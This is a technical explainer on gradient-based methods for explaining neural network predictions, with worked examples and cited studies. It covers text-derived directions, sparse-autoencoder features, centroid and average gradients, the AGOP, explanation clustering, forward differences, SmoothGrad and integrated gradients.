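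### Directions derived from text

Collecting examples for every concept takes time. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) instead derives directions from short descriptions, using CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar embeddings.

1. Fit a linear map, m = Wz + b, from the classifier's activations z to CLIP's embeddings of the same images.
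2. For a description such as "orange plumage", find the direction in z that most quickly raises the cosine s between m and the description's embedding t. This is v = Wᵀ(t̂ − s m̂)/‖m‖, where the hats mark vectors scaled to length one.
3. Scale v to length one and take its dot product with the gradient of the class's logit.
4. Repeat for 130 descriptions and report those with the largest positive slopes. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 of them from the class name, and a model that could see the image wrote the other 30.

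The formula works equally well with a centroid in place of z, but the last 30 descriptions would have to come from images of real cluster members.

With ResNet-50, a standard network, the top description had a negative slope on only 3.6% of 1,000 images. For the best rival method, which ranks descriptions by their similarity to an image of the important features, the figure was 25.4%. This comparison favours the new method, because the new method selects descriptions by their slopes. In a more demanding test, Yamauchi and colleagues moved the activations by 1% to 32% of their length and measured the classifier's confidence in its answer. Summed over six step sizes, moving towards the top three descriptions raised confidence by 0.032 on average, against 0.010 for the rival method, and moving away lowered it by 0.048, against 0.022.

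The method can reveal errors that a similarity search misses. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the top description was "wetland habitat", and most of the heron photographs in the training data showed wetlands.

The vector v is itself a gradient, so it's a reading direction and has the problems described above. The map W also limits what the text can describe. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations at this point and the CLIP embedding has 512 dimensions, so the text directions span at most a quarter of the dimensions of the activation space. Descriptions picked at random from the 130 had negative slopes 85.5% of the time, although the models had written them to suit the class. This may be because the term −s m̂ in the formula is nearly the same for every description. An analyst should therefore compare each slope with those of unrelated descriptions as well as with zero.

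### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most of the values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, the decoder vector d_j. Raising feature j by one adds d_j to the rebuilt activations, so the feature's slope is

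∂f/∂z_j = g·d_j.

Naming a centroid's gradient means computing this dot product for every feature, dropping the features that are never active in the cluster, and looking at those with the largest positive and negative slopes. People or language models name the features by reading the texts that activate them most.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats each feature as a pair: an encoder that reads from the activations and a decoder that writes to them. The feature's name comes from the texts that activate the encoder, but the slope uses the decoder, and the two may not agree. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that a decoder vector can match the true direction of a concept even if the encoder never responds to that concept. In one of its checks, the best match had the wrong sign, so steering pushed away from the concept and the measured effect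 was exactly zero.

A strongly active feature may have little influence on the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranked features by activation alone and then by a score that also used the output's gradient. Only 18.06% of the top features in the first ranking were also among the top features in the second.

The usual way to test a feature is to set it to zero and measure the change in the output. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, measure how often this changes the predicted label and how much it shifts accuracy and the predicted probabilities. They average over all texts and, separately, over the texts that activate the feature. If a feature is active in 1% of texts and removing it changes the label in half of those, the rate over all texts is only 0.5%.

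Averages of slopes can also mislead when a feature is rare. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) writes the average effect of removing a feature as the feature's average value times the output's average sensitivity to it, plus the covariance between value and sensitivity. Suppose a feature has the value 10 in 1% of texts, where the slope is 1, and both are zero in all other texts. The product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but removing the feature lowers the score by 0.1 on average. Almost all of the effect is in the covariance, which a slope at a centroid can't capture.

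Sparse features alone don't always make explanations more stable. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that detects Alzheimer's disease from clinical data. They multiplied gradients by activations and measured how much the result changed when the input changed slightly. For patients with the disease, this instability was 5.61 with raw activations and 5.63 with sparse features. It fell substantially, from 5.05 to 1.62, only when they used sparse features with a network trained to combine six explanation methods.

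### When several names fit

A score can rise steeply along many named directions at once. If the vectors for "striped" and "zigzag" have a cosine of 0.9, a score whose gradient points exactly along "striped" rises 90% as steeply along "zigzag". Kim and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate the two concepts from each other rather than from random pictures. The slope along the resulting vector shows whether the score rises toward "striped" or toward "zigzag".

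A long list of candidates also produces matches by chance. In 2,048 dimensions, the best of 130 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with any given gradient. The top name is only the best match on the list, and the list may not include the right name.

### Categories and tokens

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but some features can't change by a small amount. An applicant either owns a home (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0). Suppose the score is x + 5x(1 − x). Owning a home raises it by exactly 1, but its slope is 6 − 10x. At the centroid of a cluster in which 80% own homes, the slope is −2, which has the wrong sign. The training data contain only the values 0 and 1, so they don't determine how the score behaves in between. For such features, the analyst should replace the derivative with the difference f(1) − f(0), averaged over real members of the cluster.

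Models usually represent a feature with several categories, such as occupation, by a separate 0-or-1 input for each category. Raising the "nurse" input alone would describe someone with more than one occupation. A meaningful change switches one category off and another on, and the gradient estimates its effect as the new category's slope minus the old one's. One can also treat the category as a concept in a hidden layer, as Wenkmann and Garreau did with sex in a model that predicts income.

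Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding before processing it. If g is the score's gradient with respect to the embedding of token a, replacing a with token b changes the score by approximately g·(e_b − e_a), where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. No token lies between the two, so the step can't be made smaller, and it is often too large for the approximation to be accurate. The formula is best for finding promising replacements, which the analyst can then test by running the model on the edited text.

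For texts, it's better to cluster embeddings of whole texts and calculate the token gradients in real texts close to each centroid. Averaging texts token by token makes little sense, because the third word of one review has no particular connection with the third word of another.

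## Choosing the points: centroids, real examples or averages

The recipe differentiates the score at each cluster's centroid, but an analyst could also use a real member of the cluster, or differentiate at every member and average the results. For a cluster with members x₁, …, xₙ and centroid c, the options are:

- the centroid gradient, ∇f(c)
- the medoid gradient, ∇f(m), where the medoid m is the member with the smallest total distance to the others
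- the average gradient, [∇f(x₁) + … + ∇f(xₙ)]/n.

The centroid gradient shows how the score responds to a small change in one central input, which may not be a real example. The medoid gradient shows the same for a real input. The average gradient shows how the cluster's average score would respond if every member changed by the same small amount.

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* sets out the statistical names for these choices. The marginal effect at the means is the slope with every feature at its sample average. The marginal effect at representative values is the slope at values the analyst picks, and the average marginal effect is the mean of the slopes over the whole sample. A centroid gradient is therefore a marginal effect at representative values, where the values come from k-means. With only one cluster, it is the marginal effect at the means.

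### The average person and the average effect

Political scientists often model yes-or-no outcomes, such as a vote for one of two candidates, with an S-shaped curve. The slope of the predicted probability differs from person to person, so researchers have to decide whose slope to report. In *Behind the Curve*, Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) reviewed articles that used such models in three leading journals in 2006. In 68% of the articles, researchers calculated effects for an average case, usually with the other variables at their sample means, and in 1% they averaged the effects over the observed cases.

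Hanmer and Kalkan fitted a model of the 2004 US presidential vote to survey data. The average respondent was a 48-year-old white woman, politically independent and moderate, with an associate's degree and an income between $45,000 and $50,000. Nobody in the survey matched this full description. The model gave her a 60% chance of voting for George W. Bush, while the average over real respondents was 51%, the same as Bush's share of the actual vote. Changing her view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" moved her probability by 17 percentage points, but the same change moved the average over real respondents by only 4 points.

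Hanmer and Kalkan ran a simulation with a known true equation, in which the marginal effect of one variable was 0.400 at the means and 0.230 on average. The numbers measure different things, so neither is an error. Hanmer and Kalkan prefer the average effect because researchers' theories are about populations, not the average respondent. The same argument applies to clusters, since an explanation of a cluster is usually meant to hold for its members. Hanmer and Kalkan accept a single case if there is a reason to care about it, such as a particular senator, and this exception favours a real example over a centroid.

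Averages were also more robust when the model was incomplete. Leaving out a variable unrelated to the others lowered the effect at the means by 0.097 but changed the average effect by only 0.001. Leaving out a correlated variable distorted both, and in one case doubled the average effect. These were simple regressions, so it's an open question whether average gradients also vary less than centroid gradients when developers retrain a neural network on different features.

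A single average can still hide large differences. In a model of Boston house prices from *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, one more room per home raised a district's predicted median price by $5,430 on average, but the standard deviation of this effect was 68% of the average. A decision tree divided the districts into groups with similar effects. In one group of 113 districts, the average was $6,790 and the standard deviation was 31% of that. But splitting doesn't always help. For the effect of a lower crime rate, the standard deviation was 32% of the average over all districts, but 65% in one of the three groups that the tree found.

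### The gap between the centroid gradient and the average gradient

To find the gap, write each member as c + d, where d is its deviation from the centroid. The slope for feature j at that member is approximately

∂ⱼf(c + d) ≈ ∂ⱼf(c) + Σₖ Hⱼₖdₖ + ½ Σₖₗ Tⱼₖₗdₖdₗ.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives at c, and T contains the third derivatives. Now average over the cluster. The deviations average to zero, so the term with H disappears. The products dₖdₗ average to Sₖₗ, the covariance of features k and l within the cluster. This leaves

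average slope for feature j ≈ ∂ⱼf(c) + ½ Σₖₗ TⱼₖₗSₖₗ.

The average gradient can therefore differ from the centroid gradient only if the cluster is spread out and the score has nonzero third derivatives. The third derivatives of f = x1·x2 are all zero, so in cluster A of the earlier example the average gradient is exactly the centroid gradient, (2, 1). The medoid gradient can still differ, because a single member's deviation doesn't average out and the term with H remains. If the medoid of A were at (1.3, 1.8), its gradient would be (1.8, 1.3).

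Probabilities have large third derivatives. Suppose half the members of a cluster have log-odds of −4 and the other half +4, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.98. The centroid has log-odds of 0, or a probability of 0.5, where the probability's slope per unit of log-odds is 0.25. The slope is only about 0.018 for every member, so the slope at the centroid is about 14 times the cluster's average.

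At log-odds 0, the third derivative of the probability is −1/8. If the members are at −s and +s, the formula gives an average slope of 0.25 − s²/16.

| Log-odds of members | Slope at centroid | Average slope | Average slope from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| ±1 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.188 |
| ±2 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0 |
| ±4 | 0.25 | 0.018 | −0.75 |

The formula is accurate for tight clusters but badly wrong for wide ones, where it gives a negative slope for a probability that always rises. It shows where the gap comes from, but an analyst who wants to measure the gap should compute the average gradient directly.

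The slope at the centroid can also be smaller than the members' average slope. When the members' log-odds vary only a little, this happens if the probability at the centroid is below about 21% or above about 79%. If half the members have log-odds of 2 and half have 6, the slope is 0.018 at the centroid but 0.054 on average.

Splitting the cluster removes the gap in these examples. With one cluster at −4 and another at +4, both centroids have the correct slope of 0.018. Differentiating the log-odds also removes the gap, because their slope is the same for every member. In a neural network, however, the log-odds are usually nonlinear in the features too, so part of the gap may remain. Hanmer and Kalkan avoid odds ratios, a measure closely related to log-odds, because these ratios don't show the starting probability.

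### Centroids that no real input resembles

A centroid can be an impossible input, like the earlier one with a value of 0.5 for home ownership. Such inputs are common in published research. In nearly 20% of the average-case articles that Hanmer and Kalkan checked, the researchers said they had set all the other variables to their means, even though these included 0-or-1 variables or squared terms. Squared terms can make a centroid inconsistent. In the 2004 survey, the average age was 47, but the average of age squared was 2,528, whose square root is about 50. An input built from these averages would therefore describe someone who is 47 according to one feature and about 50 according to the other. The same problem can affect any feature calculated from others, such as the ratio of debt to income.

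Averaging many images produces a blur. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, averaged the images of each handwritten digit and classified images by the nearest average. This was right 63% of the time, compared with more than 90% for two versions of k-means that compare images in a more flexible space. The average image represented its class poorly, and a network trained on sharp digits may not behave normally on a blurred one.

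Embeddings have a similar problem. Many systems scale each embedding to length one, but the average of several different unit vectors is always shorter. For n unit vectors whose average pairwise cosine is r,

squared length of the centroid = r + (1 − r)/n.

The centroid of a large cluster has a length of about 0.71 when r = 0.5 and about 0.32 when r = 0.1. If the model rescales its input to length one, the gradient at the centroid keeps its direction but grows by a factor of 1/0.71 or 1/0.32. Loose clusters then appear more sensitive than tight ones only because their centroids are shorter. If the model doesn't rescale, the centroid is a kind of input that did not appear in training. Dividing the centroid by its length before computing the gradient corrects the length in both cases.

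A medoid avoids these problems because it is a real input. But it has peculiarities of its own, and with many features it is far from the centroid. If 1,000 features vary independently with a standard deviation of one, a typical member is about 32 units from the centroid and about 45 from another member, and the medoid is only slightly more central than the rest. It's safer to take, say, the ten members nearest the centroid and report how much their gradients differ.

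### When the score peaks at the centre

Centroid gradients fail most seriously when the score has its maximum in the middle of a cluster, as in the three clusters in a row that Baehrens and colleagues describe.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's log-odds for the middle class are

z = 9 − x1² + 0.1·x2,

so the gradient is (−2·x1, 0.1). The middle cluster has its centroid at (0, 0), and both features vary independently and symmetrically around it, with a standard deviation of one. Near x1 = 3 and x1 = −3, the model switches to the other class.

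| Summary of the middle cluster | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Medoid gradient, if the medoid is at (0.1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Medoid gradient, if the medoid is at (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Root of the mean squared slope | 2 | 0.1 |

The small effect of x2 keeps the centroid gradient from being zero, which makes the failure hard to notice. This gradient makes x2 look like the only feature that matters, although x1 decides the class. In the average gradient, the positive slopes on the left of the cluster cancel the negative slopes on the right. The medoid gradient does include x1, but the sign of the x1 component depends on which side of the centre the medoid is on.

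Baehrens and colleagues saw signs of this in handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to separate 2s from 8s and moved each picture in equal steps along its explanation vector, towards the other class. Some 8s never turned into 2s, probably because they were deep inside the cloud of 8s.

Their remedy uses second derivatives. Near the centroid,

f(c + d) ≈ f(c) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

and when the gradient g is zero, the last term determines how the score changes. Baehrens and colleagues look for the small step of a given length that most raises the probability of leaving the class. Its direction is the leading eigenvector of that probability's Hessian, meaning the one with the largest eigenvalue. For the log-odds of the class itself, which fall in every direction that matters, the equivalent is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. In the example, H has −2 for x1, 0 for x2 and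 0 for their interaction, so this eigenvector points along x1.

The Hessian gives an axis but no sign, because d and −d have the same value of dᵀHd. This is appropriate at a peak, where moving either way lowers the score, so the explanation should name a range ("keep x1 near 0") rather than a direction ("raise x1"). One neighbouring cluster may still be closer than the other, which the analyst can check by evaluating the model in both directions along the axis.

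With 10,000 features, the Hessian H has 100 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all. Backpropagation can multiply H by a vector with only as much computation as a few gradients, and repeating the multiplication converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value.

The Hessian gives no information where the score is completely flat. Baehrens and colleagues suggest fitting a smoother approximation to the classifier there, which can capture the coarse shape of the score if the border between the classes isn't too far away. The Hessian also fails for many ordinary neural networks. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have logits made of linear pieces. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the pieces together form a peak, so the analyst has to compare gradients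 at different points instead.

### The average gradient outer product

Squaring the slopes before averaging them prevents cancellation. The outer product of a gradient with itself, ggᵀ, is a matrix that contains the product of every pair of slopes. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is its average over the cluster:

G = [g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ]/n,

where gᵢ is the gradient at member i. Each diagonal entry of G is the mean squared slope for one feature. For any direction u of length one, uᵀGu is the mean squared directional derivative, so the leading eigenvector of G is the direction in which the score is steepest overall.

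In the middle cluster, the diagonal entries are 4 for x1 and 0.01 for x2. Their square roots, 2 and 0.1, are in the last row of the table above and rank x1 first. The AGOP also shows the dependence on x1 for the earlier score f = x1·x2 when an analyst pools clusters A and B. The average gradient there was (0, 1), which hides x1, but the diagonal of G is 4 for x1 and 1 for x2.

The matrix is the sum of two parts:

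G = ḡḡᵀ + V,

where ḡ is the average gradient and V is the covariance of the gradients within the cluster. The first part reflects what the members have in common, and V reflects how much they differ. In a tight cluster, V is approximately HSH, so at a peak G reveals much the same axis as the Hessian. It doesn't need second derivatives, however, so it also works for networks with rectified linear units.

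The AGOP loses the signs, so analysts should report it together with the average gradient. A useful summary is the size of the average slope divided by the root-mean-square slope. It is 1 if all members have the same slope and 0 if their slopes cancel. In the middle cluster it is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so "more x2" is a fair instruction for the whole cluster, but no single instruction about x1 would be.

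*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the AGOP to statistical papers from 1989 onwards. Machine-learning researchers took it up after *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) linked it to how neural networks learn. For a layer with weights W, the matrix WᵀW shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. The 2022 paper found that, in trained networks, this matrix is roughly proportional to the AGOP with respect to the same input. Since the AGOP can be computed for any predictor, the paper also used it to train simpler models. Its recursive feature machine alternates between fitting a model and using the model's AGOP to reweight the features.

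*xRFM* (2025) applies this method to tabular data. It divides the data into regions and fits a separate recursive feature machine in each, so every region has its own AGOP. In a model of taxi tips, the pickup location was important in one region but less important in another. A single AGOP for the whole dataset would have averaged over this difference.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested whether the diagonal of the AGOP can show which pixels matter to an image classifier. In the main test, a four-pixel shape determined the class of each 8 × 8 image, so Katakam could measure how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the shape (1 is a perfect match). One method used the mean squared slopes over the training set as the same explanation for every image. Another multiplied each image's own slopes by the square roots of these values.

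| Overlap with the correct pixels | Fixed shape, added to background | Fixed shape, multiplied with background | Moving and rotating shape | Rendered 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Image's own gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| Own gradient, weighted by AGOP | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
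| AGOP diagonal alone | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

The AGOP did well when the shape was always in the same place, but when the shape moved, the average over the training set spread across the whole image and was nearly useless. On the 3D scenes, where the network judged whether most objects were metal or rubber, the weighted method and integrated gradients both scored slightly below a random map, though Katakam reports that the weighted method beat integrated gradients by 18%. The best score on these scenes, 0.179, came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the same image.

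A further task used a rule under which slopes cancel on average. No method's overlap exceeded 0.01, although the AGOP's brightest pixel was inside the shape for 50% of the images, against 21% for the plain gradient. Avoiding cancellation therefore helped to locate the shape but not to outline it. For explanations of clusters, mean squared slopes suit features with a fixed meaning, such as the columns of a table. Slopes on the pixels of a photograph or the word positions of a text are poor candidates for averaging because those features have no fixed meaning.

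### How many clusters

More clusters make each cluster tighter, which shrinks its covariance S and the gap between the centroid gradient and the average gradient. But each cluster then has fewer members, and the reader has more lists to compare. If every data point is its own cluster, the method computes the gradient at every data point, as Pizarroso and colleagues recommend. A sensible rule is to increase k until the centroid and average gradients roughly agree in every cluster. Where they agree but both are small compared with the root mean squared slopes, the score may have a peak, and the analyst should also look at the AGOP.

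In the mutagenicity study by Baehrens and colleagues, averaging the slopes over all the test compounds as a single group was enough to recover most of the established chemistry. They ranked 142 substructures by average slope. Of the ten harmful substructures, nine had positive slopes and an average rank of 19. The tenth, which few compounds contained, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to make compounds safer had an average rank of 138.

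Baehrens and colleagues compared the distribution of slopes among steroids with that among randomly chosen other compounds. Besides the epoxide exception, they found that another harmful group, aliphatic nitrosamine, seemed to raise the predicted risk less in steroids than elsewhere. They knew of no earlier report of this in the pharmaceutical literature. The study's results held in ten other random splits of the data into training and test compounds. Because they kept the slope of every compound, they could test any grouping of compounds that a chemist suggested, which would be impossible with centroid gradients alone.

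### Clustering inputs, activations or explanations

Clusters of inputs are the easiest to describe ("young applicants with small loans"), but the score may behave differently for inputs in the same cluster. Clusters of activations group the inputs that the network represents similarly, and the result depends heavily on the layer. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered a standard image classifier's activations at individual locations in pictures. At a middle layer, the clusters corresponded to edges with a particular angle or colour, while at a later layer edges and colours were less prominent. They first scaled the activations to length one, because the activations were so widely dispersed that k-means would otherwise have produced degenerate clusters.

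Another option is to compute an explanation for every input and then cluster the explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a method of this kind, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), to find classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.)

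1. Compute a relevance map for each image, which gives every pixel a share of the classifier's output.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar maps and derives groups from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the resulting network.
4. Sort the eigenvalues and look for a large jump between neighbours, which indicates well-separated groups.

Each group then represents a typical strategy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the examples of looking at the object and looking at the background. It notes that any explanation method can supply the maps, so gradients would also work. The jump in the eigenvalues suggests how many clusters to use, a choice that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes as critical. That paper also plots the maps in two dimensions so people can inspect the groups by eye.

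Clustering examples by their explanations makes the gradients in each group similar by construction, so their similarity is not evidence that the groups are real. The members of a group may also have nothing else in common, in which case the analyst cannot describe whom the explanation applies to.

Grouping examples by content or by explanation can give very different results. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 different answers from a language model to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented each answer with an embedding of its meaning and an attribution vector, which measures how much the internal features active on the question contributed to the answer. Answers that clustered well by meaning could cluster poorly by attribution, and vice versa.

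Cho and colleagues therefore cluster answers by meaning and attribution together. Their objective adds up the spread of meanings within clusters, the spread of attributions within clusters and a penalty for having many clusters. Increasing the weight on the spread produces more clusters, from a single cluster when the weight is near zero to one per answer when it is large enough. In 94% of settings, this method gave a lower combined spread than k-means on either representation alone. This is unsurprising because neither version of k-means is designed to minimise the combined spread, but it shows that the two groupings conflict often enough for a compromise to help.

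The decision tree from the house-price example is a simpler compromise. The analyst computes the slope at every data point and trains a small tree to predict the slopes from the features. The tree groups points with similar slopes and defines each group by feature thresholds, such as "crime rate above 14.4", so the groups are easy to describe and new inputs are easy to assign.

### Explaining the score or explaining the cluster

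Readers may also want to know why an input belongs to its cluster, which is a different question from what would change its score. Kauffmann and colleagues answer it by rewriting k-means as a small neural network. They start with a soft version of k-means, in which the probability of belonging to cluster c falls with the squared distance to its centroid μ_c. The comparison with a rival cluster k then depends on the difference between two squared distances,

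‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²,

which is linear in x. The first layer of the network computes this difference for every rival. The second layer takes a smooth version of the minimum, because x belongs to c only if it is closer to μ_c than to every other centroid. The output is the log-odds of membership, which an analyst can trace back to the features.

With two clusters, the gradient of these log-odds points from the other cluster's centroid to the cluster's own and doesn't involve the score. In the example with f = x1·x2, the centroids of A and B are (1, 2) and (1, −2), so membership depends only on x2. But the score at A's centroid is more sensitive to x1 than to x2. An analyst who confused the two explanations would tell members of A to change the wrong feature.

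Membership explanations are still useful for naming clusters and checking that they make sense. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups, starting from the true groups. By the usual measure of purity, the final clusters matched the newsgroups only 45% of the time, which would normally count as a failure. But the explanations suggested that a cluster could cut across newsgroups and still make sense. Two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster because both discussed legal evidence, and the highlighted words included "court", "warrant" and "testimonial".

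## From a slope to the effect of a larger change

The gradient at any point describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Readers of an explanation usually have larger changes in mind, such as a $10,000 raise or a move from one cluster to another.

The single-feature score f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) climbs steeply from zero and levels off just below 1. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises it by 0.993. Its slope is 5 exp(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 and 0.034 at x = 1. An analyst who used the slope at 0 would predict a rise of 5, about five times the actual rise. An analyst who used the slope at 1 to predict the effect of going back to 0 would predict a drop of 0.034, about 1/29 of the actual drop.

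The second error comes from saturation, where the slope is near zero although the feature matters over a larger range. Using log-odds avoids the saturation caused by the softmax, but a network can also saturate in its hidden layers, which affects every output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one rectified linear unit (ReLU). The score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet lowering x to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

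Second derivatives help when the gradient is zero at a peak, but they help little with saturation. At x = 1 in the first example, adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss from 0.034 to 0.118, while the actual loss is 0.993. On the flat side of a ReLU, the second derivative is also zero.

This limits a recent remedy for language models. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add second derivatives because the log-probability of the next word can have a zero slope for part of the input and still respond to a finite change. One of their illustrations is the function log(1 + exp(z)) at very negative z, but there the first and second derivatives are nearly equal and both close to zero. Their method also removes each token in turn and measures how the prediction shifts, which does detect finite effects. They tested it on 2,000 passages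 that joined an irrelevant story to a scientific text containing the answer to a question, and measured how well attributions favoured the evidence over the story. The method scored between 4.25 and 5.10 for four models, while integrated gradients, a method described below, scored between −0.41 and −0.28. By the paper's own definition these scores shouldn't exceed 1, so they are best read as a ranking. The comparison also doesn't show how much the second derivatives contributed.

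### Forward differences

The most direct remedy is to make the change and look at the score. For a change h, which may involve several features at once, the forward difference is

f(x + h) − f(x).

A forward difference, the model's output after a change minus its output before, takes two evaluations of the model and is exact for that change. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* recommends that analysts use forward differences instead of derivatives, on the grounds that people interpret a derivative by imagining a step anyway ("one more room adds so much"), so they may as well calculate that step's effect.

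Forward differences also work for models built from decision trees. Such a model's score is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A forward difference with a large enough step crosses a border and measures the change in score.

The step h should match the reader's question, or it can be one standard deviation of the feature if there is no natural unit. A large step may put x + h outside the region that the training data cover, which is worth checking.

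A forward difference gives no information about what happens along the way. The same paper therefore adds a non-linearity measure, which compares the score along the path with a straight line between its two ends:

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − f̄]² dt.

Here s(t) is the straight line and f̄ is the average score along the path. The measure is 1 if the score follows the line exactly, 0 if the line fits no better than a constant, and negative if it fits worse. In the saturating example, the measure is −0.89 for the step from 0 to 1, and half the step would bring 92% of the gain rather than half. In the group of 113 Boston districts described earlier, the measure for adding one room averaged 0.93, which means the effect was close to linear for most of them.

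A high value doesn't show that the gradient is accurate, because the straight line joins the two ends and its slope can differ from the slope at the start. In the saturating example, the measure is 0.90 for a step from 0 to 0.2, but the gradient predicts a rise of 1 and the true rise is 0.63. To check whether a slope is accurate over a given step, an analyst has to compare g·h with the forward difference.

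The measure can also be used in reverse, to find the largest step for which the effect stays roughly linear. That step size would be useful to print next to a recommendation such as "more income, less debt".

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad keeps the gradient but averages it over a neighbourhood. It adds random noise to the input N times and takes the mean:

[g(x + e₁) + … + g(x + e_N)]/N,

where each eᵢ is a fresh draw of noise with standard deviation σ. It costs N gradients. The result resembles the average gradient of a cluster, except that artificial points replace the cluster's members.

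SmoothGrad measures the average slope of the score near x, so it helps with saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so at x = 2 SmoothGrad returns the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. That share is 2% for σ = 0.5 and 16% for σ = 1. The result depends heavily on σ, which the method does not determine.

### Gradient times input

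To explain the score's present value, the simplest method treats the slopes like the coefficients of a linear model. It multiplies each slope by the feature's value, g_j·x_j, or by its distance from a baseline x′:

g_j·(x_j − x′_j).

Gradient times input requires computing only one gradient. It gives the amount each feature would contribute if the score were linear with the slopes found at x. When the score isn't linear, the contributions need not add up to anything meaningful. In the running example f = x1·x2, the centroid of cluster A is (1, 2) and the gradient there is (2, 1). Gradient times input gives (2, 2), a total of 4, but the score at the centroid is only 2 higher than at zero. At a saturated point, every contribution is near zero.

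### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. For feature j,

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where ∂_j f is the slope for feature j. In words, the method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the feature's slope along the way, and multiplies by how far the feature moved. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions satisfy

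IG₁ + … + IG_n = f(x) − f(x′).

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". In the two saturating examples, with a baseline of 0, the single feature gets the full change in score, which is 0.993 in the first and 1 in the second.

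In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the model. Completeness gives a way to check whether there are enough points, because the total should match the change in the score. In the first example, that change is 0.993. With 20 equal steps, taking the slope at the end of each step gives a total of 0.874, which is noticeably too low, while taking it in the middle of each step gives 0.991.

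If the baseline is the centroid of B, (1, −2), and the input is the centroid of A, (1, 2), the line between them is (1, −2 + 4α).

- The slope for x1 equals x2, which runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0. Moreover, x1 doesn't move. Its attribution is 0 × 0 = 0.
- The slope for x2 equals x1, which is 1 all along the line, and x2 moves by 4. Its attribution is 4 × 1 = 4.

The total is 4, as completeness requires. Yet raising x1 from 1 to 1.5 at A would raise the score from 2 to 3, because the slope for x1 there is 2. So an attribution of zero means that the feature accounts for none of this particular difference, but the score can still be sensitive to it.

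People do confuse a slope with the effect of a larger change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers took attributions near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. Researchers could use such a finding to decide who may enter a trial.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost for one input |
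|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change for tiny changes here? | One gradient |
| Forward difference | How much does this particular change alter the score? | Two evaluations |
| SmoothGrad | How steep is the score on average nearby? | One gradient per noisy copy |
| Gradient times input | What would each feature contribute if the score were linear? | One gradient |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the features? | 20 to 300 gradients |

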